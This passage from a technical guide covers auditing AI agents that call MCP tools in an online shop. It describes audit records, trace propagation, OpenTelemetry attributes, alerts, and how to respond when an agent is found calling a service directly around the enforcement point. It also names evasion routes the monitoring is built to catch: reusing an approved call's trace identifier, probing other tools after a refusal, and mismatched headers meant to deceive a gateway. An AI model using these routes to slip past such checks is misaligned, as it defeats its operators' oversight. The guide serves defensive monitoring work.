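A server can also gain a tool without any deployment on the shop's side. Servers that support change notifications should notify subscribed clients when their tool list changes, and the shop can use that notification to start the tests. Since the notification isn't guaranteed, a daily comparison of each server's tool list is a sensible backup. The shop needs to use the same credential every day, because a server may show different tools to different callers.

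The first five tests can also run daily in production if they use a test order and test accounts. The outage test should run on a test copy, because cutting off the decision service in production would stop real refunds. Körbächer recommends setting a date for shutting down endpoints that accept older versions of MCP. From that date, the version test should pass only if every endpoint refuses those versions.

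### What to record for each decision

The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. MCP won't supply the missing record, since the July revision deprecated its logging feature. The documentation for its Python library tells developers that nothing in the protocol replaces it, and they should use ordinary logging instead (Model Context Protocol). The enforcement point therefore has to write its own audit record for every decision. For the $120 refund, it might contain:

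| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | `customer-7731` | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | `refund-agent` | Shows which program to stop |
| Tool | `pay_refund` | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Arguments | Order 48213, 12000 cents | Lets an analyst evaluate the call again |
| Decision | Deny, because no rule allowed it | Separates refusals from permitted calls |
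| Policy version | `2026-12-01.3` | Shows which rules applied |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e5a90b2d34f68a1c07e9d52b6f843` | Joins this record to other components' records |

The record also needs to include the time and the name of the enforcement point. The identities of the requester and the agent must come from the token or the workload identity, as they do in the authorization decision. The agent shouldn't be able to change or delete the record.

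The request ID in an MCP call can't replace the trace identifier. It only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse it later. If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must resend the call under a new ID, even if the server has already run it.

Some arguments are too sensitive to log, such as the text of an email. The enforcement point can log a hash instead, which an investigator can still use to confirm a suspected value. An ordinary hash doesn't protect short values, though. With 100,000 possible order numbers and 100,000 possible amounts, there are ten billion combinations, and a modern graphics card can try them all in seconds. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

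### How a trace joins the records

A trace groups everything that happens because of one request. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a tool call, with its start time and duration. A client can put the trace's details in the `_meta` field of an MCP message:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b2d34f68a1c07e9d52b6f843-3a9d0c71e54b826f-01"
}
```

The long number identifies the trace, and the shorter one identifies the caller's span. The `00` is the format's version, and the `01` means the caller may have recorded this trace. When the support agent changes an order, the records join up as follows:

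1. The agent's program starts a trace for the customer's request and a span for the tool call. It puts both identifiers in `_meta`.
2. The MCP server reads them and starts its own span with the agent's span as the parent. It writes the trace identifier in its audit record.
3. The server calls the orders service and sends the same trace identifier, with its own span's identifier, in an HTTP header called `traceparent`.
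4. The orders service logs the trace identifier with the change it made.

An analyst can then search for one identifier and find the agent's request, the decision and the change. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, points out that this works for both stdio and remote servers because `_meta` is part of the message.

The caller writes the trace identifier, so a match doesn't prove that somebody authorized the call. An agent could reuse the identifier of an approved $60 refund for another refund that nobody approved. The comparison should also require the same tool and arguments, and let each decision match only one executed call.

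### Where the chain breaks

| Break | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to MCP server | The server's library ignores `_meta` | Update the library or read the field in the server's code |
| Gateway or mesh | The proxy reads only HTTP headers | Copy the trace details into a header |
| Server to command-line program | The program receives no message | Pass the identifier in an environment variable |
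| Message queue | The job doesn't include the trace | Put the identifier in the signed job |
| Service to database | The query doesn't include the trace | Add the identifier to the query as a comment |
| Tool in a provider's cloud | The provider keeps the log | Record the identifier at the last component the company controls |

Strands Agents, an open-source library for building agents, has to patch private code in version 1.x of MCP's Python package to read the trace details on the server side. Version 2.x of the package passes them on without a patch.

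A small difference in field names can break the trace. Before MCP documented the names, developers might have added a prefix and written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which other software wouldn't recognize (Model Context Protocol). A gateway can also break the trace if it looks for `traceparent` in only one place. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* gives examples that send it as an HTTP header instead of in `_meta`, so a gateway should probably read both.

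That proposal also puts the user's and the agent's identifiers in baggage, a list of values that travels with the trace, so that components can use them for authorization. This seems unwise unless something else protects the values, because any caller can write its own baggage. The shop should use baggage only for searching logs.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents and MCP

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces, logs and measurements. Its conventions tell developers what to call each piece of data, so that an analyst can search many products' records with one query. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* shows that the MCP conventions have moved to a separate repository for generative AI. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, describes that repository as still in development, so the names may change. They currently include:

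| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `update_order` |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| `mcp.protocol.version` | `2026-07-28` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | `support-agent` |

OpenObserve warns against using `mcp.tool.name`, a plausible name that isn't in the conventions. Developers can write the conventions' attributes by hand or use a helper library, such as the Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026).

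Conventional tracing had spans for HTTP requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent, as the database company Greptime (2026) explains. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate conventions for creating an agent, invoking it, planning, and running a tool. These may also apply to operations that a framework performs locally, so they can describe `calculate_refund` as well as a remote call.

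OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses one span for a request to the model and its response, including any tool call in that response, and treats running the tool as a separate operation. If a trace shows a tool call in the model's response but has no span for running the tool, either the call was refused or the tool ran in code that records nothing.

The conventions have no standard attributes for the outcome of a permission check, so Kube Agentic Networking proposes some. `event.action` records whether the check allowed or denied the call, and `event.outcome` records whether the check itself worked. These are the four main combinations:

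| `event.action` | `event.outcome` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | `success` | The policy allowed the call |
| `deny` | `success` | The policy refused the call |
| `deny` | `failure` | The check failed, and the enforcement point refused the call |
| `allow` | `failure` | The check failed, and the call ran anyway |

The outage test should produce the third combination for `update_order`. The fourth combination should raise an alarm unless the shop lets that tool run during an outage. The proposal also adds a span when a call fails because no rule allowed it, so an analyst can tell a missing rule from a deliberate ban.

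The agent's own spans may not show a refusal. In one of the proposal's examples, the gateway refuses a call to delete a customer's data, yet the agent's span for that call has the status "OK". Elastic, another monitoring company, publishes sample code that marks a span as failed only if the tool's function throws an error, so a tool that returns a refusal as an ordinary result would look successful. Alerts should therefore use the enforcement point's records.

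The shop can adopt the conventions now, but it should keep its audit record in its own format and translate the attribute names when it exports data. Otherwise, a renamed attribute could silently disable an alert.

### Useful alerts

| Alert | What it may reveal | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A service ran a call with no matching decision | An unchecked route | A log entry arrived late |
| An agent contacted a service for the first time | A new direct connection or a stolen credential | A planned deployment |
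| Refusals fell suddenly | A policy in logging-only mode, a rule that is too broad, or a new way around the check | A quiet day, or a fix to a faulty agent |
| An agent tried several other tools after a refusal | A search for a way around the check | Ordinary error recovery |
| A client repeatedly sent headers that didn't match the body | An attempt to deceive a gateway | An outdated tool definition |

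The first alert is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing the route. Like the coverage figure, it relies on the target service's own log or, for tools that access only local files, on the host's records.

A fall in refusals is easy to overlook because it looks like an improvement. If the shop normally saw 40 refusals an hour and each was independent, an hour with 20 or fewer would occur by chance about once in 2,700 hours. But real refusals come in bursts, for instance when an agent keeps retrying, so the shop should base its alert threshold on its own history.

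The daily tests are a more reliable signal because each run should produce a known set of refusals. If one is missing, the shop can raise an alarm immediately, without statistical analysis.

The NSA also recommends detecting malformed requests, authorization failures and violations of role limits. A single header mismatch is usually harmless. For example, if a server's developer has just exposed another argument as a header, a client with the old tool definition will omit that header. The server will refuse the request, and the client should then fetch the new definition and retry.

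### Reducing false alarms

Suppose a service handles 50,000 calls a day and 0.1% of the decision records arrive late. An alert for every unmatched call would produce 50 false alarms a day, and people would soon ignore them. Waiting ten minutes before comparing the logs should remove most of these. The team can also send one alert for each new combination of agent, service and tool, with a count of the calls.

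For new connections, the alerting rule can check the agent registry first. If somebody registered the connection that morning, a log entry is enough. The security team may not know which calls are normal for an agent, so the agent's developers should help write the rules.

An analyst should never silence an alert just because the call was harmless, since an unchecked `get_order` call for the right customer uses the same route as one for the wrong customer.

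### Sensitive data and log volume

The NSA recommends logging exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of each result. This helps investigators, but it also creates a second copy of customers' data, which may be less well protected than the original. OpenTelemetry makes the attributes for a tool's arguments and results optional.

A reasonable compromise for the shop is to log order numbers and amounts as they are and store a keyed hash of free text. Access tokens should never appear in a log. Before the support agent calls an outside company's server, the shop should remove the trace baggage so that the customer's identifier isn't sent along with the request.

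Logging every call produces a manageable amount of data. Snap's gateway handles about 11.6 million calls a week. At an assumed 1 KB per audit record, the logs would take up about 600 GB a year. Storing full arguments and results at 50 KB per call would take roughly 30 TB a year.

Many companies save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to find slow services but not unchecked calls. If the shop kept 1% of its decision records, 99% of properly checked calls would appear unchecked. The shop can sample the detailed spans as long as it keeps every audit record. Kube Agentic Networking also limits the detail by requiring a record of only the rule that determined each decision and making it optional to record the other rules.

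### After finding an unchecked route

Suppose an alert reveals that the support agent has been calling the orders service directly, using an internal address in its code and a key that the service accepts. The shop should respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the credential.** The agent may also use this key for legitimate calls, so the shop should have a replacement ready that works only through the gateway. If an attacker may be using the key, the shop should revoke it at once and accept an interruption. Calls can continue until cached answers and derived tokens expire.
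2. **Close the route.** The shop removes the address from the agent's code, blocks the connection in the network policy and makes the service reject direct callers. Removing the address alone isn't enough, because another developer could add it again.
3. **Identify the affected calls.** The period starts with the first direct call in the service's log or the flow records and ends when the last token expires, not when somebody pressed "revoke".
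4. **Add a test.** It should repeat the original call from the same host and under the same account.

The third step can involve too many calls to review by hand. At 6,200 unchecked calls a day, a route that stayed open for 30 days carried 186,000. A script can send each call to the decision point to check whether the policy would have allowed it. The script should use the policy version and the order's owner from the time of the call, since either may have changed. If the policy would have refused 1% of the calls, people need to review 1,860, starting with those that changed data or paid out money.

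This works only if the orders service logged the arguments. If it logged only a hash, the shop could tell that the agent changed an order but not which one. Calls that the policy allows could also have come from an attacker with the agent's key, so if the shop suspects theft, it has to review those calls as well.

Before relying on the new test, the shop should run it on a copy of the old setup. If the test doesn't reach the orders service there, it isn't reproducing the route, and a refusal after the repair wouldn't show that the repair worked. The shop can then run the same test from every other agent's host, since a developer who put an internal address in one agent's code may have copied it into others.
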